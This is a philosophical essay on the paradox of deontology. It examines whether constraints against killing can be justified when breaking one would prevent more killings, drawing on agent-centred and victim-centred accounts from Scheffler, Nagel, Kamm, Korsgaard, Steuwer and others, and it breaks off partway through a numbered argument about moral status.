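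Scheffler leaves room for such a reply. He thinks a defender could try to reconcile constraints with maximizing rationality by granting that killings are objectionable but arguing that this is only part of the reason for the constraint. The defender would then have to supply the rest. Merely adding an agent-relative goal, "that I not kill", would not be enough for Scheffler, because that goal seems to get its importance from the general objection to killing. In his 1982 book he used a strategy of this kind to defend people's freedom to give their own projects extra weight. That freedom could explain why the protagonist is not required to minimize killings, but not why he is forbidden to, and Scheffler could not find a parallel argument for the prohibition.

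Alternatively, a defender could accept the conflict and argue that maximizing is only one part of rationality. She would have to show that constraints express another form of rationality that we also recognize. Pointing out that constraints seem natural would not be enough, because the reasoning against them seems natural too. If she showed only that, Scheffler says, human practical reason might still be "at war with itself".

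### Respecting a rule and promoting it

A common defense of constraints distinguishes respecting a rule from promoting respect for it. A chess player who respects the rules will not cheat in her own game to stop two other players from cheating in theirs. She may report them, but respecting the rules means playing by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes familiar forms of deontology as holding that each agent should obey moral norms and should not try to maximize obedience to them.

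This distinction exposes an ambiguity in Nozick's question. Someone concerned about violations may want them not to occur, and that concern does seem to favor having fewer of them. But Nozick defined the believer in constraints as someone who does not treat the absence of violations as a state to bring about. As Lippert-Rasmussen observes, the believer's concern is therefore of some other kind, and Nozick's question does not show that the believer acts against it.

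The philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, whom Bruns quotes, thinks constraints seem paradoxical because people combine the idea that it is good to keep constraints with the idea that the role of agency is to bring about goodness. If both were true, people should make sure constraints are kept as often as possible, even if they must break one to do so. Chappell rejects the idea about agency, because some actions express what we value rather than produce more of it. For example, a man who attends his friend's funeral expresses his love for the friend, and it would be strange to ask whether he could have generated more love by spending the afternoon elsewhere.

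Bruns thinks this is uncharitable to the critics, and he has a point. Scheffler applies maximizing rationality only to someone who already accepts that a goal is desirable. He does not claim that all action aims at producing goodness. Chappell does show that it can be good for people to keep a rule without this being something for everyone to maximize. The chess player shows that one can coherently obey a rule without promoting it, but no one's life depends on whether two strangers cheat at chess. When five lives are at stake, a critic can reasonably ask why respecting the rule against killing should mean only obeying it.

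Bruns agrees that constraints do not assign goals, and he adds another objection to Scheffler's principle. Chris hopes that his children will one day think he was a good father, but he does not make this his aim. Suppose he must give his son either chocolate ice cream or rat poison. The ice cream is more likely to bring about the result he hopes for, but he chooses it because good fathers do not poison their children. So hoping for an outcome does not explain why it is rational to do what leads to it. The example suggests that a deontologist could prefer fewer killings without having to guide her actions by that preference. It does not show that following Scheffler's principle leads to bad choices, since Chris would still choose the ice cream if he followed it.

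Bruns therefore restates the paradox in terms of reasons. Ron is selling a cabin in the forest. A developer who would tear it down offers £42,000, and a buyer who loves it as it is offers £35,000. Ron has a reason to take the higher offer and a reason to see the cabin in good hands, and he should do whatever he has most reason to do on balance. The protagonist likewise seems to have a reason not to kill the bystander and a reason to prevent each of the five murders. Since all six killings are equally objectionable, the balance seems to favor killing. This version does not assume that morality sets goals, so the deontologist cannot answer it by distinguishing respecting from promoting. She has to explain why the reason not to kill prevails over the other five reasons, or deny that those five exist.

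### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz described how one reason can defeat others without outweighing them, by being a reason not to act for them. He called this an exclusionary reason. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of a promise. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and then a neighbor invites you to a delicious brunch. The brunch is a good reason to skip lunch, and your promise does not make it any less delicious. But the promise gives you a reason not to break your word for something like a brunch.

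Raz called a promise of this sort a protected reason. It combines an ordinary reason, here a reason to go to lunch, with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some of the reasons against going. You may still break the promise if an elderly relative urgently needs your help, because the promise does not exclude reasons of that kind.

A constraint might work in the same way. The protagonist would have a reason not to kill the bystander, and also a reason not to kill for the sake of preventing other killings. He would not be allowed to count the five murders as a reason to kill, so they would not have to matter less than the one killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that deontologists seem to need an account like this. Without one, it is hard to see why the reason to obey a rule should always defeat the reason to prevent many violations of it, especially when the rule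 is not very stringent.

The trouble is that exclusionary reasons, as Raz understood them, affect what should guide a person but don't change the balance of reasons. Heuer says a person then ought both to conform to the balance of all her reasons and to avoid being guided by the excluded ones. Take a parent who has promised to choose a school only by what is best for the child. If the best school is expensive and far away, the fees and the commute remain real reasons against it, though the parent may not act on them. If the best school happens to be cheap and close, the parent can meet both requirements by choosing it for the child's sake.

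In the case of the five murderers, this gives the wrong kind of prohibition. It forbids the protagonist from killing the bystander in order to prevent the murders, but the balance of reasons may still support killing him. If the protagonist killed the bystander out of spite, he would not violate the prohibition, because he would not be acting for the excluded reason. A deontologist wants to say that the killing is wrong whether the protagonist does it from spite or to save the five.

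Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, considers a stronger kind of exclusion, on which an excluded consideration has no bearing on whether the act is right. He thinks many people understand deontological rules this way, believing that the good results of a forbidden act don't count in its favor. If this were correct, the argument from the balance of reasons would fail, because preventing the five murders would not count in favor of killing the one.

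But Moore thinks common opinion is mistaken here. Preventing a death is a good reason to act, and he agrees with Raz and Heuer that a rule cannot make a good reason stop counting. He also considers a psychological kind of exclusion, a reason not to think about certain things. Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach held that it is immoral even to think about breaking such a rule to avert bad consequences. Moore replies that such thinking could be dangerous only if those consequences do not count, so a ban on thinking about them cannot show that they don't.

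Moore thinks that the consequences always count, but that the badness of violating the rule usually outweighs them. He compares the consequences to water behind a dam, an analogy he credits to Raz. All the water contributes to the level, though someone standing in front of the dam sees none until it spills over the top. This view is easier to understand than exclusion, but it brings back the original difficulty, because five killings involve more of the badness of killing than one does. Moore therefore has to give special weight to the killing that the agent himself would commit, and to justify that weight.

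So exclusion describes the structure a constraint would have, if there were any constraints, but does not explain why any rule should have that structure. The structure makes sense for the promise, because a promise that could be broken for any attractive brunch would be of little use to the friend. It is less clear why preventing five murders should be an excellent reason to call the police but no reason at all to kill someone.

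### Whether there is reason to prevent wrongdoing by others

The remaining way to resist Bruns's version is to deny that the protagonist has reasons to prevent the other killings. In *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, Segev asks whether deontologists have any reason to stop other people from breaking constraints. Suppose the surgeon in Transplant is about to kill her healthy patient, and a colleague could offer her a drink that would make her fall asleep and forget the plan. Segev thinks we would naturally answer that the colleague should offer it.

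Standard deontological theories do not support this answer. They forbid doing harm, intending harm or using others as a means, and a colleague can stand by without doing any of these. The same theories usually include a duty to promote good outcomes when people can do so without personal sacrifice and without breaking a constraint. If the colleague leaves the surgeon alone, one person dies and five live. So these theories seem to imply that he should not offer the drink, which is a strange conclusion for someone who opposes the surgeon's act.

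One could widen the rule against intending harm to cover letting harm happen on purpose. A colleague who stood by because he wanted the five to receive the organs would then be acting wrongly, but one who stood by because he was too lazy to fetch the drink would not. It would be odd if only the kinder motive made inaction wrong.

Consequentialists don't face this puzzle, because if an act is wrong for making things worse, the same fact gives everyone a reason to prevent it. Segev therefore suggests that a failure to solve the puzzle could support an argument for consequentialism.

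That would be a lot to conclude from a judgment that, as Segev himself shows, weakens when the details change. It does not seem worth injuring anybody to stop someone from telling a completely harmless lie. Suppose you can either stop an attacker from destroying one person's arm or save another person from losing an arm and a finger in an accident. Segev thinks you should prevent the accident, even though this lets the attack go ahead. And if a villain has already pushed the large man off the footbridge, and the man's body on the track will save the five, we feel much less sure that we should pull him clear.

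These cases suggest that when we want to prevent wrongdoing, we care mainly about what will happen to the victims. If so, deontologists can plausibly say there is little or no reason to reduce the number of violations as such. According to Bruns, Heuer went further in earlier work and argued that there is no reason to prevent rights violations as such, only a reason not to commit them. She held that an action's moral worth depends on the agent acting for the right reasons, which nobody can do on someone else's behalf.

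Denying that there are reasons to prevent rights violations removes fewer reasons than it seems to. Suppose Jones is about to throw a child into a pond and you could easily hold him back. You obviously should, and if the reason isn't that Jones would be violating a right, it must be that the child needs protection. Heuer accepts such reasons. The protagonist then has reasons to protect five people, and these seem to favor killing the bystander just as strongly as reasons to prevent violations did.

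### Bruns's two paradoxes

Bruns thinks that defenses of constraints keep running into this trouble because the paradox of deontology is two problems. Nozick and Scheffler had the first in mind, the rationality paradox. Whatever makes one killing worth avoiding seems to make five killings more worth avoiding, so it seems irrational to refuse to minimize killings. A deontologist can answer by naming something of value that killing the bystander would not promote. She then faces the value paradox, because she must explain how it can be morally appropriate to care so much about that value when more people are about to suffer the same harm.

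In the earlier case, you could murder your rich uncle to prevent James from murdering his two uncles. Suppose you refuse because your aim is never to be a murderer. Refusing achieves that aim and killing would defeat it, so your refusal is rational even if rationality requires maximizing. James's uncles could follow this reasoning and still think that you cared too much about your own record and too little about them. You could reply that their complaint is against James, who is about to kill them. That may be a good reply, but it is a moral defense of your aim, which requires more than showing that the aim is coherent.

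The same thing can happen if you appeal to your victim instead of yourself. You might say everyone has a moral status that makes it wrong to kill them even to prevent more killings, and that a permission to murder your uncle would deny this status to everyone. Someone who values the status can rationally refuse to kill, and Bruns himself defends a version of this view. But James's uncles have the status too, and it will not keep them alive. They can ask why it matters more that killing them is impermissible than that nobody kills them.

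## Explanations that appeal to the agent

Many attempts to explain constraints begin with the person who has to act. On this approach, the rule against killing gives each person the aim of not killing anyone, rather than of reducing the total number of killings. Someone who refuses to kill one person to prevent five killings has done everything the rule requires of him, and only the murderers have broken it.

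In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling (1998) explain this kind of aim with an everyday example. Lee insures her house because it is hers. If her reason were that everyone should insure their own house, she ought to leave hers uninsured whenever this would lead more owners to insure theirs, and nobody expects that of her. McNaughton and Rawling find a similar structure in the common thought that one should not sink to the terrorists' level to stamp out terrorism.

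So aims of this kind are coherent, but it is still unclear why the rule against killing should work like Lee's reason for buying insurance. Her reason comes from her stake in the house, which she can give up by selling, whereas the protagonist can't get rid of the rule. The reason for the rule also seems to lie with the bystander, who would lose just as much if someone else killed him. Thomas Nagel raised this puzzle in *The Limits of Objectivity*, his 1979 Tanner Lecture on Human Values, where he asked how there can be a reason not to twist someone's arm that is not equally a reason to stop other people from twisting it. Scheffler had a similar doubt about agent-relative goals.

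Schuessler (2020) bases constraints on accountability, and holds that each person is morally accountable for less than consequentialists suppose. That is a sensible start, but we still need to know what a person is accountable for. The traditional answers are what he intends and what he causes.

### What the agent intends

Nagel imagines that you have a car accident on a lonely road, and your passengers are badly hurt. In the only house nearby, an old woman is looking after her small grandchild. She has a car but no telephone, and your desperation frightens her so much that she locks herself in the bathroom. You can't find the car keys. It occurs to you that she might tell you where they are if you twisted the child's arm outside the door.

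Whether to twist the child's arm seems a serious dilemma, even though a twisted arm is a minor harm compared with your friends' not getting to a hospital. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, adds a second case. You are driving a badly injured stranger to the hospital when you pass the house and see the old woman about to twist the child's arm herself. He thinks you may drive on, because the stranger's pain is far worse. The same harm to the child seems to count for much more when you would be the one inflicting it.

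Nagel's explanation relies on the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology. It forbids intending harm to an innocent person, whether as an end or as a means, but can permit an act when the same harm is a foreseen side effect. On this doctrine, the worker's death in Switch is a side effect, while hitting the large man in Footbridge is the means of rescue.

According to Nagel, intention matters so much because people who aim at something let it guide what they do. If twisting the child's arm doesn't hurt him enough, you have to twist harder. His cry of pain gives you a reason to stop, yet it is what you were hoping to hear. The bystander in Switch, by contrast, does nothing to keep the worker on the track and would be delighted if he jumped clear. Nagel thinks that evil is by its nature something we should try to eliminate, so a person who aims at it is "swimming head-on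 against the normative current".

In the five-murderers case, if the protagonist's first shot only wounds the bystander, he has to fire again to prevent the murders. If he refuses to shoot, he isn't trying to bring about the murders and would be glad if they failed. This difference gives him a special reason not to kill, even if he doesn't believe that one killing is a worse event than five.

Someone who does harm only as a means might protest that he is guided by the good, since he would let go of the child's arm as soon as the grandmother produced the keys. Nagel agrees that the act looks like this from outside, when we compare states of the world as if we were taking a multiple-choice test, but from inside, the person is hurting a child. Nagel thinks both points of view are essential to us and the conflict between them has no natural resolution. He explains why killing the bystander seems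 so terrible to the person who would do it, but he doesn't show that this should decide the matter. He even says that the deontological outlook can seem "primitive, even superstitious" beside an impartial respect for everyone's interests.

It is also hard to say exactly what people intend. Someone who pushes the large man off the footbridge needs his weight but could sincerely hope that he survives. If so, his death looks like a side effect, and the doctrine no longer obviously forbids the push. A defender could extend the doctrine to any deliberate use of a person's body that is sure to kill him. That gives the verdict most defenders want, but the objection is then to using the man and no longer relies on Nagel's point about pursuing evil.

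Another problem is that someone can do an acceptable act from a bad motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who turns the trolley in Switch because he hates the lone worker, knowing that he will also save the five. If intentions determine what is permissible, he acts wrongly, although someone else could permissibly turn the same trolley to save the five. It seems better to say that he did a permissible thing for a horrible reason. Steuwer therefore suggests asking whether the act has a justification that doesn't require anyone to aim at harm. Turning the trolley has such a justification, but twisting the child's arm doesn't, because it works only if it hurts the child.

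### What the agent causes

Other philosophers explain the wrong by what the agent causes. Someone who holds a baby's head under water until it drowns has killed it, while someone who sees a baby lying face down in a puddle and walks past has behaved abominably but has only allowed it to die. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. The protagonist would kill the bystander but only allow the five murders, so he may have to refrain even though more people will die.

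On this explanation, killing the bystander is wrong whatever the protagonist intends. But turning the trolley seems to be wrong too, because it also kills someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several ways philosophers have narrowed what counts as causing a death. On these views, a person who redirects an existing threat from many people toward fewer does not cause a death in the relevant sense. Neither does a rescuer who cuts the rope when a falling man is about to drag him down too, because he only speeds up a death that was already imminent. Someone who drives terrorists to the policeman they plan to kill, because they will otherwise kill the driver's family, only enables the killing.

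Philosophers may have drawn some of these distinctions to fit verdicts they had already reached. In ordinary English, a person who sends a trolley into a worker kills him. The five-murderers case doesn't depend on the disputed distinctions, though, because the protagonist would clearly be killing the bystander.

Some deontologists combine the two approaches and forbid only killings that carry out an intention to kill. This avoids treating a careless driver as a murderer. It also avoids condemning someone who forms an intention to kill for a good purpose when he is sure he can't carry it out.

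None of this explains why it should matter so much whether a person does harm or allows it. Steuwer gives two reasons. First, people identify with what they do. If our actions mattered only as means to results, having killed someone would be just another bad event, and it would be hard to make sense of remorse. Second, each person has a special responsibility for his own life. Someone who kills him decides for him how his life and body are used, whereas someone who fails to save him does not. Steuwer borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of people to swimmers in separate lanes. We must sometimes cross into another lane to help, but the rule against crossing to interfere is stricter.

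*Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay on the website LessWrong, objects that the distinction between doing and allowing does not matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed. The five potential victims have good reason to agree, since they will die whether the protagonist commits their murders or allows them. Steuwer can reply that people also care about who has authority over their bodies. That seems true, but it would be surprising if many cared about it more than about staying alive.

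A further question is whether allowing a murder is worse than allowing an accidental death. Steuwer imagines two trolleys heading for workers on separate tracks. A villain started one, the other broke loose by accident, and you can divert only one. Steuwer thinks you may save either group or toss a coin. If he is right, the protagonist should regard the five murders as five deaths he could prevent, and the fact that they are murders gives him no extra reason to act. The five-murderers case is then much like Transplant. If it is wrong to kill one person to save five from organ failure, it is also wrong to kill one person to save five from murderers, and for the same reason.

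### The clean hands objection

Many people find this way of explaining a constraint unattractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions its "narcissistic flavor". Five people are about to die, and the agent seems worried about whether he will become a killer. Nagel himself once asked what gives a man the right to put the cleanness of his hands above the lives of many other people. Bruns treats this worry as one form of his value paradox, since we expect moral values to matter beyond one person's limited perspective.

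The objection that someone who refuses to kill is concerned with his own moral record is sometimes unfair. A mother who feeds her own child before helping other children has an agent-relative reason, but she is probably thinking about her child, not her record as a parent. Similarly, someone who refuses to kill a bystander to prevent five killings may be thinking about the bystander. The constraint doesn't make things comfortable for him either. If one of the five is his sister, he must still refrain, even though he may spend the rest of his life wishing he had killed the bystander.

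This answers a complaint about motives, but the complaint about justification is more serious. If killing the bystander is wrong because it would stain the protagonist's character, the explanation is about the wrong person. The bystander's death should not matter mainly for its effect on the protagonist. Steuwer observes that a concern with clean hands would also seem to rule out killing someone who wants to die. If we think this person's wishes can affect whether the killing is wrong, we must already believe that the rule against killing is at least partly about the victim.

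The objection is most damaging to a person who tries to minimize his own killings, because he really is concerned with his own record.

### Kamm's bomb

Frances Kamm devised a case to show what is wrong with that aim. You have planted a bomb that will kill five people. You then realize that this was terrible, but the only way to stop the bomb is to shoot a sixth person and put her body over it. This case is intrapersonal because killing one person would prevent you from having killed five. According to Steuwer, the vast majority of philosophers who write about such cases think the constraint still applies and you may not shoot her.

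Suppose you aim to kill as few people as possible. If you shoot the sixth person, you will have killed one person, and if you don't, you will have killed five, so the aim favors shooting her. In the original case, the same aim favored refraining, because the protagonist would kill one person by acting and nobody by refraining. The table shows how the answer changes as the aim becomes narrower.

| Aim | The five murderers | The bomb |
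|---|---|---|
| As few killings as possible by anyone | Kill: one killing instead of five | Kill: one killing instead of five |
| As few killings as possible by me | Refrain: none instead of one | Kill: one instead of five |
| As few killings as possible by me from now on | Refrain: none instead of one | Refrain: none instead of one |

Only the last aim forbids the killing in both cases, and it does so because it leaves out the bomb you have already planted. A defender who wants to explain constraints by giving each person an aim must therefore either make the aim relative to time as well as to the agent or give up the usual judgment about the bomb. Steuwer reports that Heuer takes the second option, arguing that constraints do not apply to such cases.

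Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that calling constraints agent-relative does not settle what you should do about the bomb you planted. She rejects the view that you may violate a constraint to minimize your own violations, and defends a duty that is relative to both agent and time. As Steuwer explains her argument, the reasons for making constraints relative to agents equally support making them relative to times. This has some appeal, because you decide what to do as a particular person at a particular moment, and you can't go back and undo planting the bomb, just as you can't make someone else's choices.

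Steuwer doubts that time can matter this much. Suppose that you poison five people and, a year later, could save them only by killing someone and making an antidote from his organs. Even if a year seems morally significant, the killing would be just as wrong a day or an hour after the poisoning, and it is hard to believe that a gap of a few seconds could determine whether it is wrong. He also thinks that the argument for relativity to agents does not carry over to times. I am not responsible for your actions in the way that I am for mine, but I am as responsible for what I did last year as for what I do today. This objection to treating the two kinds of relativity alike seems right to me, though it does not affect Johnson's verdict about the bomb.

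### An argument from consistency over time

In *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, Côté (2021) argues that we sometimes have a duty to do what Johnson forbids. On his view, if I can keep myself from violating several rights later only by violating fewer now, I should do so, provided that the rights I would violate later are no less stringent. He derives this duty from widely accepted consistency requirements on choice.

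A decision in two stages shows how consistency can make trouble for a duty that is relative to time. Suppose that a hundred people will die on Wednesday unless Dana saves them, and that a hundred lives are enough to make it right to kill two people. On Monday, she can save the hundred by killing one person. If she waits, she can still save them on Tuesday, but only by killing two other people. She has three possible plans:

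- Kill one person on Monday, which saves the hundred.
- Wait and kill two people on Tuesday, which also saves the hundred.
- Wait and kill nobody, in which case the hundred die.

If Dana compares these plans in advance, she should choose to kill one person on Monday, since this saves the hundred with fewer killings. But suppose she considers each day separately. On Monday, she knows she will save the hundred on Tuesday if she waits, so waiting does not endanger them. Killing someone on Monday would only prevent her from killing two people on Tuesday, and a time-relative duty forbids her to kill for that reason. She therefore waits, and on Tuesday she kills two people to save the hundred.

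Dana has followed her duty at both stages and carried out a plan she would have rejected at the start. If consistency requires her to avoid this, she should kill one person on Monday to prevent her own later killings.

She might also avoid the problem if the hundred lives already justify killing the one person on Monday, because then she doesn't need a separate duty to minimize her own violations. A person who accepts an absolute constraint would refuse to kill on Tuesday as well, so her plan is consistent, although a hundred people die.

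It also matters that Dana's later killings would be justified. If I expect to murder five people next week unless I kill someone today, I should decide not to murder anyone. As Steuwer notes, I can't claim that killing now is necessary when I could refrain later. If I would kill the five while sleepwalking, I couldn't choose to refrain, but it is doubtful that I would be violating their rights.

Fullhart argues that a self-defeating theory can still be internally consistent and guide action. A theory is self-defeating if following it leads to avoidable outcomes that are bad by its own standards. Many philosophers think this is enough to reject a theory, and arguments like this one often rely on that assumption. If Fullhart is right, Dana's story doesn't refute a time-relative duty. Even so, the two people she kills on Tuesday seem to have a reasonable complaint about that duty, since she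 could have saved the hundred by killing only one person on Monday.

The story is also less relevant to Kamm's bomb case than it might seem, because Dana can form a sensible plan before making any of her choices. The person in Kamm's case has already made the most important choice by planting the bomb, when the only decent plan was not to plant it.

### What people owe to each other

Promises suggest a way to explain constraints without counting violations. Heuer finds promises easy to explain this way because if Max has made a promise, she owes it to a particular person to keep it, even if someone else, Chloe, then breaks two promises.

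Heuer thinks killing is the difficult case. The protagonist has promised the bystander nothing, and may never have met him. For the explanation to cover killing, the bystander must have a similar claim on the protagonist without a promise.

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993), tries to show that a bystander killed to prevent five killings has grounds for complaint. She begins with a problem for Nagel's view that constraints are agent-relative reasons. Suppose you have a reason of your own to climb Kilimanjaro and you don't climb it. I may think you are being irrational, but you can tell me that it is none of my business. If the reason not to kill the bystander belonged only to the agent in this way, the bystander could notice that the agent was ignoring a good reason, but he would have no grounds for complaint, because his own murder would be none of his business.

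Korsgaard concludes that the agent and the victim share the reason not to harm the victim. The victim can ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Anyone who would resent such treatment has to recognize the victim's right to object. On her account, the victim objects above all to being used in a way he could not consent to.

Korsgaard applies this to a story by Bernard Williams in which a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot. He offers to free the rest if Jim, a foreign visitor, shoots one of them. She thinks Jim should try to find out what the prisoners want. If the oldest steps forward and asks Jim to shoot him, this doesn't make everything all right, but it helps. If the prisoners say they would rather die than ask an innocent man to kill, it becomes easier to imagine refusing. The number of lives at stake is the same either way, so an account that only counts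 deaths or killings cannot explain why their answer matters.

This makes the refusal to kill look less self-absorbed, since the protagonist is responding to the bystander's demand. But the five potential victims can also demand that he consider how he would like it if someone left him to be murdered. Korsgaard accepts that people have a claim on our help when they desperately need it, and that we resent indifference much as we resent being used. She therefore needs a reason to put the bystander's demand first.

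Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, defends a version of this approach that he also sets out in his thesis. The bystander would have a complaint against the protagonist for killing him. The five would have the same kind of complaint against their murderers, but against the protagonist they would have only the less serious complaint that he failed to save them. This explains why claims not to be killed count differently depending on whom they are against, which theories of aggregation could not explain. It also explains why consent can matter, because a person who wants to die may have no complaint.

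Kamm's bomb is a hard test for this explanation, since all six people now seem able to complain that you would kill them. Steuwer denies that their complaints are the same. He describes an attacker who has stabbed someone and is wondering whether to give first aid before the victim bleeds to death. If he dies, she will have killed him by stabbing him, but if she now does nothing, she allows him to die, just as a stranger who did nothing would. You have likewise finished planting the bomb, so your choice is between killing the sixth person and allowing the five to die.

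Unlike a stranger, you have put the five in danger. Steuwer agrees that you owe your own victims special help, and that you should save them before others who need rescuing just as badly. But a special obligation does not permit you to move your partner up a waiting list for kidneys, or to kill a bystander to save your own child. He thinks your obligation to the five is limited in the same way, so it does not permit you to kill someone else for them.

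He also turns the clean hands objection against the aim of minimizing one's own killings. A person deciding about the bomb should ask "What should I do?" If she instead asks what she should end up having done, she is thinking about her moral record when she should be thinking about the people in front of her. This explains the case better than saying that a few minutes make a moral difference, because it treats the planting and the shooting as separate actions, however close together they are.

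Steuwer's explanation is weakest on the number of people you could save. Steuwer says your obligation is to each of the five individually, so we should compare each one's claim with that of the person you would kill, whose claim is stronger each time. But if we compared people one at a time in an ordinary rescue, saving five strangers would have no advantage over saving one. Anyone who thinks we should save the five in that case has to explain why numbers count there but not when preventing five killings requires killing someone.

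### Whether the explanation covers strangers

A constraint against killing has to protect people with whom the agent has no connection. McNaughton and Rawling recognize that this makes it different from a duty to a friend or to someone the agent has made a promise to. They describe two ways to extend the idea of a relationship to strangers. One appeals to the relationship I would have with someone I tortured, which is much worse than the one I would have with someone I allowed another person to torture. The other appeals to a moral relationship that already exists between all people, for example because they share a common humanity.

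The relationship between killer and victim and the relationship of common humanity can both hold between strangers, but each faces a problem as an explanation of why the agent must not kill one bystander to prevent five killings. The first begins only when the agent kills someone, so saying that he must avoid it comes close to repeating that he must not kill. The second exists beforehand, but he shares it with the five potential victims as much as with the bystander, so it can't explain by itself why he should favor the bystander. McNaughton and Rawling accept that they have not derived the constraint from anything more basic. They think every moral theory has to stop somewhere, and that "do not treat people like this" is as good a stopping place as "produce the most value".

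Korsgaard holds that "all human interaction is personal". If I am about to kill a stranger, he has the same standing to object as a friend would. This seems plausible, but the view makes the constraint depend on claims that people have simply as people, and the five have those claims too.

Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Civic Trust*, starts his explanation with our trust in strangers. He points out that riding the subway would be intolerable if we could not trust most other passengers not to push us onto the tracks. He calls this civic trust. It involves being unafraid to interact with people and being open around them, without relying on secrecy or constant vigilance to keep them from using what they know about us to harm us. He argues that a person can be worthy of civic trust only if she observes certain constraints, and that being worthy of it is part of living in harmony with others.

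Preston-Roedder's account clearly condemns someone who would kill strangers for their wallets, but its implications are less clear for a surgeon who would kill one patient only to stop a colleague from killing two. If she prevented more murders than she committed, an average patient might be safer with her around. Preston-Roedder says that being unafraid of people is appropriate when interacting with them does not raise one's total risk of loss, so a patient might have no reason to fear her. The openness he describes is more helpful here, because a patient with useful organs would have a reason to hide this from the surgeon, who might use the information to kill him.

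The explanation also assumes that people may sometimes pursue their own aims even when they could do more good by doing something else. Preston-Roedder acknowledges that some act consequentialists would reject one of his background claims and so would not be persuaded by the account alone. A defender of constraints might accept the assumption, but she still has to explain why the patient may keep his organs when his death would prevent two murders. Steuwer's answer was that the surgeon would be taking over a decision about the patient's life and body that is not hers to make. If that is the reason, the constraint depends more on the patient's authority over himself than on anything special about the surgeon.

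## Explanations that appeal to the victim

If a surgeon may not kill her patient because his body is his to control, the constraint rests on the patient's rights rather than on facts about the surgeon. Many deontologists begin with every potential victim's right not to be used, without consent, as a means to other people's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the means principle and applies it to a person's body, labor and talents.

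### The right not to be used

The means principle forbids pushing the large man in Footbridge because the rescue needs his body. It allows turning the trolley in Switch because the worker contributes nothing to the rescue. Turning it is permissible even for someone who does so out of hatred for the worker. Walen's *In Defense of Patient-Centered Theories of Deontology* (2021) accepts this and adds that such a person commits a separate and lesser wrong by acting on a disrespectful reason.

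The principle against using people doesn't fully explain the rule against killing. A man who murders a rival out of jealousy doesn't use him for anything, so defenders of the principle have to condemn the murder on other grounds, such as the harm it does. In other cases the principle seems too strict. Suppose that everyone in a lifeboat will starve unless the others kill and eat one of them. The principle forbids the killing because it uses the victim's body, even though he would have died anyway and his death would save the others.

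It is also hard to see why using someone should be so much worse than killing him as a side effect, since he dies either way. Kamm (2024) describes side constraints as having priority over the greater good, so that we may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect them. She says the challenge is to explain what the constraint on harming amounts to if it still allows us to turn the trolley.

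Walen calls the things a rescuer may treat as available to her her "toolkit". The bystander in Switch may use the switch, even though it belongs to the trolley company, because five lives matter far more than the company's control of its equipment. The five would lose this means of rescue if she had to respect the worker's claim not to be killed. Walen thinks we should limit claims that burden others in this way, so five claims to be saved can outweigh the worker's. The large man's body was never in the toolkit. If he stays on the bridge, the five are no worse off than if he had never existed.

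A critic could ask why saving five lives can justify using the company's switch but not the man's body. Walen answers that people can be morally expected to make small sacrifices for strangers but not to give up their lives, and that the same limit applies when others would impose the sacrifice. He thinks this is also true of some property. If a man owns all the available supply of a drug and needs every dose to live, a doctor may not take it to save five other patients, even though she wouldn't have to touch him.

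### The Loop case

Judith Thomson's Loop case poses a problem for the means principle. The side track curves around and rejoins the main track on the far side of the five. A large man is standing on the side track. If a bystander turns the trolley, it will hit and kill the man, and his body will stop it. If he were not there, the trolley would go around the loop and kill the five from the other direction.

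The bystander now needs the man's body, so according to the Encyclopedia, the means principle forbids turning the trolley. Yet people who accept the principle often find that they would allow turning it, as Kamm remarked in *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009). Their reaction is understandable, because Loop differs from Switch in having a stretch of track beyond the man, which the trolley never reaches, and it is hard to believe that this could turn a permissible act into a terrible wrong.

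Kamm suggested that turning the trolley in Loop may not break the principle. Turning it removes the threat the five face from the front but creates a new one from behind, which the man's body blocks. The bystander would not turn the trolley if the man were not there, but Kamm distinguishes acting because someone will be hit from acting in order to hit him. In the footbridge case, the agent must aim to get the man onto the track.

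The distinction is real. A woman may leave a window open because she knows her neighbor will close it if it rains, without leaving it open to make him do so. But the man on the loop has little reason to care about the distinction, since the plan works only because the trolley crushes him. Kamm's principle for such cases allows harm that results from achieving a greater good but forbids harm that leads to it. Bruns reads this as ruling out turning the trolley in Loop, so even sympathetic readers can disagree about what the principle implies. Someone who is surer that turning the trolley in Loop is permissible than they are of any principle has reason to doubt that pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong simply because the rescue depends on his body.

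### Why equal rights bring the paradox back

Loop does not affect the five-murderers case much, because the protagonist in the five-murderers case has to aim at the bystander's death. But even if killing the bystander plainly violates his right not to be used, a theory based on that right faces the virulent form of the paradox. If the five murderers want their victims' organs, killing the bystander results in one violation of the right instead of five.

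The Encyclopedia suggests that rights-based theories would do better to make the duty personal to each agent. I must not use John, even to stop other people from using Mary and Susan. This blocks the argument for killing the one, but the explanation then depends again on the agent or, as Steuwer prefers, on the agent's relation to the victim.

Another response, from Voorhoeve, is that caring about something does not always mean wanting as much of it as possible. Someone who drops a demanding friend to make time for two new ones hasn't shown that she cares deeply about friendship, and perhaps rights are similar. Kamm replied that rights are different, because if we can protect either one person or five from having their rights violated, without mistreating anybody, we should protect the five. So the number of violations matters, and a defender of constraints has to explain why preventing more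 violations doesn't justify killing the bystander.

### Kamm's argument from moral status

Kamm found her explanation by thinking about a case in which your own bomb will kill five people unless you kill a sixth. She judged that you may not kill the sixth, so she doubted that a concern with who does the killing could explain constraints. She instead asked what a permission to kill would imply about the victims.

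Her argument relies on a distinction between what happens to people and what it is permissible to do to them. Bruns explains it by comparing freedom with a moral status. You lose your freedom if someone locks you in a room, but you are still a person whom nobody may lock up. Inviolability is a status of this kind, and torturers and murderers cannot take it away. Applied to the five murderers, the argument runs as follows:

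1. What others may and may not do to a person fixes part of her moral status.
2. If the protagonist may kill the bystander to prevent five murders, the bystander is someone whom others may kill for that purpose.
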